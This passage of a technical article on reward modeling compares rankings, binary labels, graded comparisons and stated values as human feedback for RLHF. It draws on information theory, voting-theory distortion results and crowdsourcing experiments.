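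The researchers suspect a mismatch over length, because the models relied less on it as training went on, while some judges favor long answers. They had the models pick the best of 256 answers, then had two automatic judges score the picks. On Alpaca Eval, whose scores rise with length, the largest model did best after 0.6 million pairs. On Arena Hard, which instructs the judge to value concise answers, it kept improving until 10 million pairs.

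This resembles the mismatch that the unscrambling account describes, yet ranked pre-training still raised the fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on human votes by 1 to 2 points. With 7,000 or more comparisons to learn from, the model evidently gained more from the forum data than it lost by having to revise the order. Binarised data might have helped more, but Wang and colleagues did not include it, and no one seems to have repeated the 2021 comparison.

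One of their smaller experiments suggests that this stage doesn't need fine distinctions in quality. They trained separate models on pairs whose vote totals differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, or 11 and more. The model trained on the widest gap scored 5 points higher than the model trained on the narrowest on one benchmark, 4 points lower on another, and about the same on the rest.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed votes from pre-training altogether. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, they argue that a different standard can often reverse the order of a set of answers, so no single ranking can prepare a model for every task. During pre-training, their model receives three answers to a prompt, two from the same language model and one from a different one, and learns to give the matching pair a higher score. Human preferences enter only in fine-tuning, when people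 rank three answers. The best becomes a reference, and the model learns to score the second as closer to it than the third is.

Dou and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reward model predicted human preferences 5.8 points more accurately on average than a model built on Wang and colleagues' largest one. Much of that lead may come from the reference answer, which the other model had not been trained to use, and versions without the new pre-training were also competitive on this test. The reinforcement learning results are better evidence for the pre-training itself. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained with Dou and colleagues' reward model averaged 63.2 on 20 benchmarks, compared with 60.8 when the reward model had skipped pre-training and 56.5 before any reinforcement learning.

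*GRAM* (2025) uses a simpler task with no preference labels, in which the future reward model learns to write two responses to each prompt. In *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025), the reward model predicts preferences for unlabeled data, a second model supplies reasons for them, and the reward model trains on both. *WildReward* (2026) drops annotated preference pairs from the main training as well and instead uses feedback from real conversations with users. Its reward models match or beat conventional ones on standard benchmarks.

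## How much information each kind of label can carry

Askell and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same answers in two formats, so their results do not show how much more a developer can learn from a ranking than from a thumbs up. Information theory gives part of the answer by measuring the information in a record in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a record that can take $M$ different forms carries at most $\log_2 M$ bits.

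### Counting the possible records

An annotator can put $K$ answers in $K!$ orders, so a full ranking without ties carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. Accepting or rejecting each of the $K$ answers gives $2^K$ possible sets of labels, so the $K$ labels together carry at most $K$ bits.

| Answers | Full ranking, at most | Labels, at most | Labels, if annotators accept 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 bit | 2 bits | 0.6 bit |
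| 3 | 2.6 bits | 3 bits | 0.9 bit |
| 4 | 4.6 bits | 4 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 9 | 18.5 bits | 9 bits | 2.6 bits |

With two or three answers, binary labels can carry more information than a ranking. Two labels can record that both answers are good or that both are bad, while a comparison has only two possible results. With four or more answers, a ranking can carry more, and the gap grows because each new answer can go anywhere in the existing order. A ninth answer has nine possible places, so ranking it adds up to 3.2 bits, while labeling it adds at most one.

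A ranking also takes more work than binary labels. Sorting nine answers by comparing two at a time can take 19 comparisons or more, because each comparison yields at most one bit, while giving each answer a binary label takes nine decisions. Rankings therefore carry no more information per decision, but they carry much more per answer read, and reading probably takes most of the annotator's time when answers are long.

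Finer scales also increase the maximum information a label can carry. A rating from 1 to 5 carries up to 2.3 bits, so rating nine answers could record up to 20.9 bits, more than ranking them could. *Llama 2* uses a graded comparison with four levels in each direction. Its eight options can carry up to 3 bits, three times as much as a plain comparison.

### What lowers the ceilings

A label carries a full bit only if annotators accept half of the answers. If they accept a share $p$, it carries at most

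$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. That is 0.88 bit at an acceptance rate of 70% and 0.29 bit at 95%. At 95%, two labels together carry 0.57 bit, less than the ceiling of a single comparison. The break-even point for two answers is an acceptance rate of about 89%. Accept-or-reject labels therefore become less informative as a model improves, unless the developer raises the standard for acceptance.

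Binary labels also miss any difference between two answers when the annotator accepts both or rejects both. If an annotator accepts $a$ of $K$ answers, the labels separate $a(K-a)$ pairs. With nine answers, that is at most 20 of the 36 pairs, and only 8 if the annotator rejects a single answer.

Disagreement between annotators partly makes up for this. Suppose the chance of acceptance follows a logistic curve, so that 88% of people accept A, which has a quality of 2, and 69% accept C, which has a quality of 0.8. One person might give both the same label, but the acceptance rates over many people would distinguish them.

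Errors also reduce the information a comparison can carry. If both answers are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, and the annotator picks the better one with probability $q$, a comparison carries $1 - H(q)$ bits about which is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, so that comparison carries 0.16 bit. A comparison of A with D carries 0.87 bit, and one of B with C only 0.007 bit.

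That calculation concerns only which answer is better. Close pairs are more useful than lopsided ones for estimating the size of the gap. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2 for B and C but about 0.75 for A and D. The estimate for A and D is less precise because annotators choose A almost every time, and the difference between 98 and 99 choices out of 100 shifts the estimated gap by 0.7.

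*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a nearly even split may mean either that the two answers are equally good or that the annotators paid little attention. In the paper's model, the information in each comparison grows with the square of attention, so halving attention cuts the information to a quarter. Collecting more careless comparisons does not show which explanation is right.

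Noise can change how the formats compare. Suppose a learner knows that the four blue sky answers have qualities of 2, 1, 0.8 and −2, but not which answer has which quality. If an annotator ranks them according to the Plackett-Luce model, the ranking carries about 1.8 bits about the assignment, out of a possible 4.6. If the annotator accepts or rejects each one according to the logistic curve, the four labels carry about 1.0 bit. If all four answers were 5 points better, the ranking would be as informative as before, but nearly all the labels would be "yes" and they would carry almost no information.

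This example assumes the same kind of noise in both formats. Real annotators may judge more reliably in one format than in the other, which could widen or reverse the difference.

### Why 36 pairs are not 36 facts

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons but carries at most 18.5 bits of information, because the comparisons are not independent. If the annotator has put A above B and B above C, the pair "A over C" adds nothing, so the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. Thirty-six independent comparisons would carry up to 36 bits, since they could come out in about 69 billion ways, but only 362,880 of those form a consistent order.

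The errors are also correlated. An annotator who misreads one excellent answer and ranks it last gets eight pairs wrong. A learner that treats those eight pairs as independent evidence will be far too confident that the answer is bad.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes how much a learner loses when rankings are split into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The paper assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to estimate the weights. This resembles training only the last layer of a preference model. The paper also assumes that annotators rank answers exactly as the Plackett-Luce model predicts.

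There are two ways to estimate the weights from the same rankings. One maximises the probability of each complete ranking. The other splits each ranking into pairs and maximises the product of the pairs' Bradley-Terry probabilities, as if the pairs were independent. Both estimates converge to the true weights. With $d$ features and $n$ rankings, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many rankings. With enough data, however, the estimate from complete rankings varies less around the true value. Treating overlapping pairs as independent, as InstructGPT does, is therefore sound but somewhat wasteful of data.

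Zhu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three features and 10 to 500 rankings. Complete rankings gave a smaller error than pairs as the number of rankings grew, and the gap was wider with nine answers per ranking than with four. Their theorem is weaker for small samples. The error bound they proved for complete rankings grows faster with $K$ than the bound for pairs, which they attribute to a loose proof.

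This result has limited practical importance because a neural preference model learns its features as well as its weights, and people do not follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Developers have still used the complete-ranking loss in real systems, and Lambert names the early Starling models as an example. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training simulated agents with rankings from a vision-language model, describes the trade-off similarly, saying that splitting a ranking keeps the data but discards its joint structure.

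Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of using a ranking that the developer already has, so their theorem does not show that longer rankings are worth collecting. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) addresses that question more directly and finds that a learner needs fewer samples when each one ranks more answers. But each sample is a complete ranking, and ranking nine answers takes more work than comparing two. Zhu and colleagues consider only short rankings because people have trouble comparing many things at once. They cite a recommendation of no more than seven, though Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked up to nine.

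A large set of comparisons can also carry too little information about some answers. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers, one of which rarely appears in the data, so its estimated score stays uncertain and can come out too high. The estimated weights converge by a measure that counts only the directions the data cover. But however many comparisons the learner collects, the answer with the highest estimated score is still worse, on average, than the best answer. They solve this by lowering the scores of poorly covered answers before choosing. The penalty for drift in RLHF has a similar effect, since it keeps the language model near the kinds of answers that people have judged.

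### What comparisons leave out

The blue sky ranking does not show whether any of the answers was good enough, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Collecting more or longer rankings does not help, since the amount also cancels in every step of the Plackett-Luce model. This amount, $c(x)$, can differ for each prompt $x$, so if a preference model gives 3 to an answer about cooking and 3 to one about tax law, the two answers need not be equally good.

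RLHF can work without this information. Adding $c(x)$ to every score changes the training objective by the same amount for every language model, so the best model stays the same. The missing zero point matters when a developer uses the scores for something else, such as withholding bad answers or finding prompts that the model handles badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises against treating a raw score as a measure of absolute quality. It recommends testing a preference model on new comparisons and on its effects in use.

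One remedy is to let annotators reject every answer shown. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds this "outside option" to the choices and sets its score to zero. An answer's score is the logarithm of the odds that someone chooses it over rejecting everything, and a positive score means that the answer is acceptable. In the blue sky example, A's score of 2 would mean that people prefer it to rejection 88% of the time. With this option, a comparison also carries the kind of information that an accept-or-reject label provides.

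In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use yes-or-no labels to recover even more information. Their preference model gives each answer an average quality and a spread, because people may agree about one answer and disagree sharply about another. Comparisons alone can't determine the level or scale of these numbers. For example, doubling every average and spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

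Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no questions about each answer, one with a low bar and one with a high bar, are enough to find the average and spread of people's opinions of it. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people say an answer clears the lower bar while 50% say it clears the higher one. If opinions follow a normal curve, their average and spread must both be 1. In tests on four preference datasets, adding such labels consistently improved the preference models and the language models trained with them. But the labels came from other preference models and AI judges, so the tests do not show how consistently people would apply the two bars.

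Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) proved in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* that binary labels and comparisons can each be strictly more informative than the other. They study a simple statistical problem in which a learner sees random numbers and tries to estimate an unknown parameter $\theta$ of the distribution that produced them. Each label correctly shows whether a number's probability density is above a fixed threshold, and each comparison correctly shows which of two numbers has the higher density.

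The exponential distribution has density $\theta e^{-\theta x}$, which falls as $x$ grows, so the smaller of two numbers wins every comparison, whatever $\theta$ is. Comparisons therefore add no information about $\theta$ beyond the numbers themselves. "Accept" and "reject" labels do add information, because the point at which they switch depends on $\theta$. With these labels, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, rather than only $1/\sqrt{n}$ without them.

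For a normal distribution with an unknown centre, comparisons can instead be more informative than pass/fail labels. If the threshold is so strict that every number fails, the labels add no information. Comparisons still help because the number nearer the centre always wins, so each result shows which side of the pair's midpoint the centre is on. Comparisons have the same advantage in a version of the problem where every number passes. With a threshold in between, both formats give the fast $1/n$ rate.

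Jourdan and Flammarion also show how to use labels when the threshold is unknown. They pair every accepted number with every rejected one, which produces comparisons that are correct wherever the threshold lies. The estimate still improves at the fast rate with the normal distribution, but with the exponential distribution the conversion loses all the useful information in the labels.

The speed of these results depends on error-free feedback, since in their model of noisy labels the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The two examples of what each format misses hold however much feedback is collected, because comparisons never supply the missing zero point and labels cannot show an order when everyone accepts every answer.

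### When the strength of a preference helps

A graded comparison can carry more information than a plain one, but two papers seem to disagree about whether a learner benefits. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that grades help, while Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) proved in *When Less Is More* that discarding them can produce a more accurate ranking. In both papers, "binary" feedback means a plain pairwise comparison, so neither result concerns accept-or-reject labels on single answers.

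Liu and colleagues turn each judgement into a number from 0 to 1. A plain comparison gives 1 if the annotator prefers the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second. A tie gives 0.5, and rating the first answer "slightly better" might give 0.75. They train the preference model on these numbers with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that accepts fractions. Their main assumption is that, for every pair, the average of the numbers equals the share of people who prefer the first answer.

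If this holds, a plain comparison is a noisier version of a graded one. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer. Plain comparisons, each recorded as 0 or 1, average 0.7. Graded ones have the same average but stay closer to it, so the model has less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of models can fit random noise. They prove that it is never higher with graded comparisons than with plain ones. A lower value gives a better guarantee that a model will do as well on new data as on its training data.

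They then trained two small preference models, based on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, with four kinds of feedback. The accuracy figures below come from RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons from outside the training data.

| Feedback | Possible values | Variance if 70% prefer the first answer | Llama accuracy | Gemma accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 0, 1 | 0.21 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
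| Three levels | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.06 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.02 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | Any from 0 to 1 | 0 | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties, and going from three levels to five added less than a point. On new pairs from the training dataset, the four kinds of feedback differed by about half a point or less. A larger preference model, rather than people, supplied the shares, and the researchers drew the labels at random so that their averages matched the shares. The experiment therefore shows how much grades help when the assumption is true, but doesn't test whether human grades satisfy it.

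Xu and colleagues make a different assumption. In their model, the gap in quality between two items affects which one the annotator prefers, but not how strongly. Write $\gamma$ for the gap and $k$ for the recorded result, which is positive if the first item wins and larger in size if the preference is stronger. The probability of each result is proportional to

$$e^{\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma) + \psi(k)}$$

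where $\phi$ is an increasing function, and $\psi$ sets how often annotators use each strength and has the same value for $k$ and $-k$. The gap appears only together with the sign of $k$. Once the winner is known, "much better" is just as likely for a tiny gap as for a huge one, so the strength is pure noise.

A counting rule can rank items using either graded or binary labels. With graded labels, it adds up the values of $k$, whose sign shows which item a person prefers and whose size shows how strongly. After binarisation, it counts each result as +1 or −1. Suppose two people find A slightly better and record +1 each, while a third finds B much better and records −4. The graded total is −2, so B wins, but the binarised total is +1, so A wins.

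Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, the chance of an error with binarised data becomes negligible compared with the chance with graded data. The size of the effect depends on how much the strengths vary. If annotators choose the better item 73% of the time and record a strength of 1 or 4 at random, adding up the grades takes about 46% more comparisons to be as reliable as counting wins. In simulations with 40 items and four levels of strength, binarised data produced fewer wrongly ordered pairs in every setting. With only two items and few comparisons, grades sometimes did better, probably because a count of wins often ends in a tie.

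They also tested the rule on film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site. They turned the difference between a user's ratings of two films into a graded comparison, then used 70% of these comparisons to decide which film people preferred and predict the other 30%. Counting wins predicted them better than adding up rating differences. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test, like win counting, measured only which film each user preferred, and the film that wins most often in one part of the data is the best guess for the other part. A test of how much people enjoyed the films could have favored adding up rating differences.

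The two theorems cannot contradict each other, because their assumptions can both hold only if annotators always report the strongest preference. Suppose 73% of people prefer A, and everyone chooses between "slightly better" and "much better" by tossing a coin, as Xu and colleagues' model allows. If "slightly better" counts as 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and "much better" counts as 1 for A and 0 for B, the average is about 0.67, but Liu and colleagues' assumption requires 0.73. The random use of "slightly better" pulls the average towards a tie, so it understates the share of people who prefer A.

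Binarisation does not create information either. In Xu and colleagues' model, the probability of a result is the probability of the winner multiplied by the probability of the strength, and only the probability of the winner depends on quality. A maximum-likelihood learner would therefore ignore the strengths and do exactly as well with graded data as with binarised data. The harm comes from the counting rule, which weights each vote by its recorded strength, so a 4 counts four times as much as a 1.

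Whether a developer should keep the grades depends on why annotators say "much better". If they say it more often about pairs where other people agree on the winner, the grades carry information about the gap between the two answers. If some annotators use strong words more often than others, the grades are mostly noise. A developer can check by having several people judge the same pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest making the grades more meaningful by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer.

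Developers can also use grades to filter pairs, without adding the grades up. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta kept only the pairs with the two strongest grades when training Llama 3, and treated both grades alike. This discards the finer distinctions but also removes many close pairs. Filtering makes sense if strong grades identify the more reliable comparisons, but if the strengths were pure noise, it would only reduce the amount of data.

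## What rankings cannot reveal

A language model answers every kind of prompt with the same weights, so training that improves some answers can make others worse. Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how much each improvement matters, but a comparison records only which answer is better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) and *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proved that training on comparisons can therefore produce the wrong model, even with unlimited, error-free data.

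### Two small improvements against a large one

Whitfill and Slocum's example has two models and three prompts. On one prompt, Model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two prompts, an improvement worth 0.2 on each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is better by 99.6 in total.

A second developer might value the medical improvement at only 0.1, perhaps because a doctor checks every answer. This developer's comparisons would be the same, with A ahead on the medical prompt and B ahead on the other two. A training method that uses only comparisons must therefore give both developers the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more comparisons or longer rankings doesn't help, because each one orders answers to a single prompt.

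Unlike the missing zero point, this problem can affect which model is better. Multiplying the value of every answer to the medical prompt by 1,000 could make a different model better, but error-free comparisons would stay the same.

The proof matters only if training forces such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run and found that it ended higher than it began for 27% of them, although the average loss fell. They read this as a sign of trade-offs between prompts, but it could also mean that the model failed to learn what people wanted on those prompts.

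The Bradley-Terry model uses errors in people's comparisons to estimate the size of the gap between two answers. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two pairs would get similar score gaps because agreement shows how easily people see a difference, which need not match how much it matters. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the preference model has to estimate the level of agreement from similar pairs.

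### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If $w$ is this amount, the preference model trains on the loss

$$L = \left(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}} - w\right)^2$$

which pushes the gap between the scores towards $w$. They also made a version of DPO with this loss.

Five people gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. They reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the answer they preferred. No money changed hands, and the researchers rescaled the amounts so they could be compared across annotators. On a small set labeled by several people, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

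The model trained on amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained by ordinary DPO. This suggests that the amounts aren't just noise. However, only the first model was trained to minimise this error, so some advantage was to be expected.

A better test by Whitfill and Slocum compared the methods' choices with people's opinions of whole models. The models in each pair differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge each model as a whole. Training on amounts favored the model that the annotator preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, in which training on amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (ties counted as right for both). The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

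In a simulation where an existing preference model supplied the true values, training on the exact gaps raised the average value of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers 50% more than training on the winners alone. The simulated amounts contained no human error, so this shows what amounts could add at their best. The same training with the human amounts gave smaller gains:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on amounts |
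|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The theory predicts the shift from style to substance, but both models were close to chance overall. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for drift. With a weaker penalty, the model trained on amounts favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and the ordinary DPO model 50%. With a stronger penalty, both favored it only 34% of the time.

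Stated amounts may differ from what people would pay. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a way to tie them to real payments. Participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four assistants, and the researchers drew one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least its cost price got access at that price. Since the bid didn't affect the price, nobody could gain by understating or exaggerating. The bids measure the value of a whole model, which is what a developer wants to know, but they don't show which answers made the model valuable.

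### Queries as voters

Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through voting theory. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies learned in pre-training, such as answering directly or checking each step. Further training only teaches it which strategy to use for which query. If the model can't distinguish between some queries, it has to treat them alike. Choosing a strategy for them then resembles an election in which the queries are voters and the strategies are candidates.

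Their example has three queries that the model can't distinguish. With one possible set of values, it looks like this:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Points | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |

The points come from the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for last. Strategy A wins, although C is worth much more. C is a compromise candidate that is nearly the best on every query but never the best.

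RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, which ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry preference model produces this ranking when there is enough data and no limit on the scores.

A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. If C were worth 0.1 on every query instead of 0.9, all three rankings would stay the same, but A would be the right choice. No rule based only on the rankings can be right in both cases.

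Zhao and colleagues also prove how large the loss can be. They measure it by distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the trained model's average value. Suppose a model has 100 strategies and can't distinguish between ten equally common groups of queries, each with a different favorite strategy. However the training method uses the rankings, the model must use at least one of the ten favorites no more than 10% of the time. Suppose also that the group with this favorite gets a value of 1 from it and almost nothing from any other strategy, while the other groups get about 0.01 from every strategy. Always using that favorite would give an average value of about 0.11, but the trained model gets at most about 0.02, so the distortion is nearly 6.

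In general, the worst-case distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The theorem holds for any pretrained model and any training method, provided there are far more queries than the model can distinguish. In the three-query example, a model that could distinguish all three queries could learn from comparisons alone to use A for the first two and B for the third, which would achieve the maximum value of 3.

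The square-root bound assumes error-free comparisons. Errors help reveal how strongly one answer is preferred only if they depend in a known way on the size of the gap between the answers' values. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of Bradley-Terry in which an answer worth $u_1$ beats one worth $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Values of 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same choice probabilities as 0.5 and 1, so the choices don't show how much is at stake in a query. The worst-case distortion here grows in proportion to the number of strategies itself.

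The usual logistic form is more helpful. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treated people with different tastes as the voters, each of whom makes one comparison. Assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with the gap in value multiplied by a number $s$ that sets how reliable people are. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is then

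$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{s}+1}{e^{s}-1}$$

When $s$ is 2, people pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 88% of the time, and the distortion is at most 1.3. When $s$ is 5, they do so 99% of the time, but the bound on distortion rises to 2.5. More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse because error-free choices no longer reveal how strongly anyone feels (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*).

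### Why reasoning may suffer more

Zhao and colleagues think this problem affects reasoning more than instruction following or safety training, where RLHF has worked well. Good reasoning often relies on cautious strategies such as backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step to check or correct it. They examined answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and found that the vast majority of backtracks served no purpose. But a model can't easily tell in advance when it will need to backtrack, so it does better to backtrack often. Backtracking is therefore a compromise candidate that makes easy answers longer but corrects some hard ones.

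Suppose a direct strategy and a backtracking strategy solve the same 70% of problems, only backtracking solves another 20%, and neither solves the remaining 10%. If annotators prefer the shorter answer whenever both are correct, the direct strategy, whose answers are shorter, wins 70% of comparisons and loses 20%, even though it solves fewer problems.

In a test of whether annotators have this preference, Gemini 2.0 Pro compared two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both with OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's annotators and with a brief request to pick the better answer. This supports one step of the argument, but the judge was an AI model rather than a person, and because every answer was correct, the test left out the cases in which backtracking wins.

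### The same test for accept-or-reject labels

Neither paper's proof covers accept-or-reject labels. The reasoning extends to them, but the analysis here is an inference from both papers.

If every answer either succeeds or fails, and every success is worth the same, a label records an answer's full value and a model's acceptance rate equals its average value. In the backtracking example, the rates are 90% with backtracking and 70% without, which is the right order. Comparisons would also work if annotators declared a tie whenever both answers succeed, since backtracking would then win 20% of comparisons and lose none. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar rule, calling a tie unless one answer is significantly better, but only for tasks where such a coarse idea of success is enough.

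Binary feedback also doesn't show when some successes matter more than others. An accepted medical answer and an accepted joke each count as one "yes", even though their stakes differ.

Binary labels also don't record how good an answer is when quality is graded. In the three-query example, an annotator who accepts everything above 0.5 accepts C on all three queries and A on two, so the labels correctly favor C. But if C were worth 0.6 on each query, the labels would be the same even though A would be the better strategy, with a total of 2 to C's 1.8. A stricter annotator who accepts only answers above 0.95 would always reject C, even when it is worth 0.9.

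Labels can still be more useful than comparisons, depending on where the annotator sets the threshold. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, an annotator who rejects only dangerous answers would reject Model B's medical advice and accept everything else. Model A would win on labels, although it loses two of the three comparisons.

In special cases, averaging over many annotators can recover how much they value an answer. If their thresholds for accepting an answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 90% of them accept an answer worth 0.9, and the acceptance rate again equals the average value. Halpern and colleagues show that win rates from comparisons can reliably identify the answer with the highest average value only if the chance of preferring one answer to another rises linearly with the gap in their values. There is no particular reason to expect annotators to fit either pattern.

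### How much is lost in practice

Both theorems concern worst cases. They show that any given method will fail for some set of values, but they don't show how often real values cause such failures. Ordinary DPO favored the right model in 83% of Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt tests, so counting wins was usually good enough there. Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. A method that gave everyone the same mix of coffees had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. A method that used group membership reduced this to 1.08.

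Later work has also softened the case against RLHF itself. Gölz and colleagues had found that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model would write. Without the mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This result concerns disagreement between people, so it doesn't address Whitfill and Slocum's objection, which applies even when the model has only one person's preferences to satisfy.

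Developers can also collect some of the missing information. In a graded comparison, the medical improvement might count as 4 and each small improvement as 1, so Model A would win by 4 to 2. But no improvement can count for more than the top grade. If Model B had five small improvements instead of two, it would win by 5 to 4, even though those five would be worth only 1 in total. Actual scores avoid this limit, and a few may be enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a constant, and the number of scores it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that annotators could provide such information by flagging especially poor answers.

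Another approach is to rank the comparisons themselves by how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates strength from how quickly an annotator chose or how many annotators agreed. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are faster than others, so the method ranks response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator. It then trains the preference model to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences. Such a ranking can cover several prompts and, if accurate, can determine every value up to a common shift and scale under reasonable assumptions. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61 to 83% of the data. Like agreement rates, however, response times may not reflect how much a difference matters, because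 an annotator can spot a spelling mistake as quickly as a dangerous error.

The main argument against using sizes at all is that they are noisy. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that a preference model's ranking of answers was a better training signal than its scores. GOPO modifies GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model write several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread. GOPO instead replaces the scores with evenly spaced values from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. On summarising and chat, models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters improved faster with GOPO, and AI judges preferred their answers at most stages of training.

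Both algorithms remove the sizes of score differences, so this doesn't show that those sizes are useless across prompts. When GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, two answers with scores of 0 and 100 get the same training signal as two with scores of 0 and 0.2. Even if a preference model had learned from Whitfill and Slocum's amounts that the medical error matters 500 times as much as a spelling mistake, GRPO would remove that information before updating the language model.

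## How reliably people and AI judges give each kind of label

The earlier calculations assumed that annotators make the same kind of errors in every format. Several experiments have tested this assumption by collecting the same judgements in different formats. Most of them compared choices between two items with numeric scores, so they give only indirect evidence about accept-or-reject labels.

### Comparing and scoring in seven crowdsourced tasks

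In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They randomly assigned each task's 100 workers either to compare items in pairs or to give each item a number. In one task, some workers chose the bigger of two circles, while others estimated how much of a box each circle filled.

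The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings. If a worker put one circle at 30% and the next at 40%, that counted as choosing the second. A tie counted as half an error. Five of the tasks had correct answers. For taglines and search results, which had none, "error" means the share of answers that disagreed with each other.

The team published revised figures a year later, in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). In each cell below, the first number is for comparing and the second for scoring.

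| Task | Error, 2014 paper | Error, 2015 paper | Median time, 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
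| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |

In the 2014 figures, comparing was more accurate than scoring in every task. In the revised figures, the gap for city distances shrinks from 29 points to 3, and scoring is slightly more accurate for taglines. A rough calculation from the reported spread of the answers suggests that only the gap for circles, and probably the one for piano notes, is clearly larger than chance would produce. Comparing had little or no advantage for taglines and search results, the tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers.

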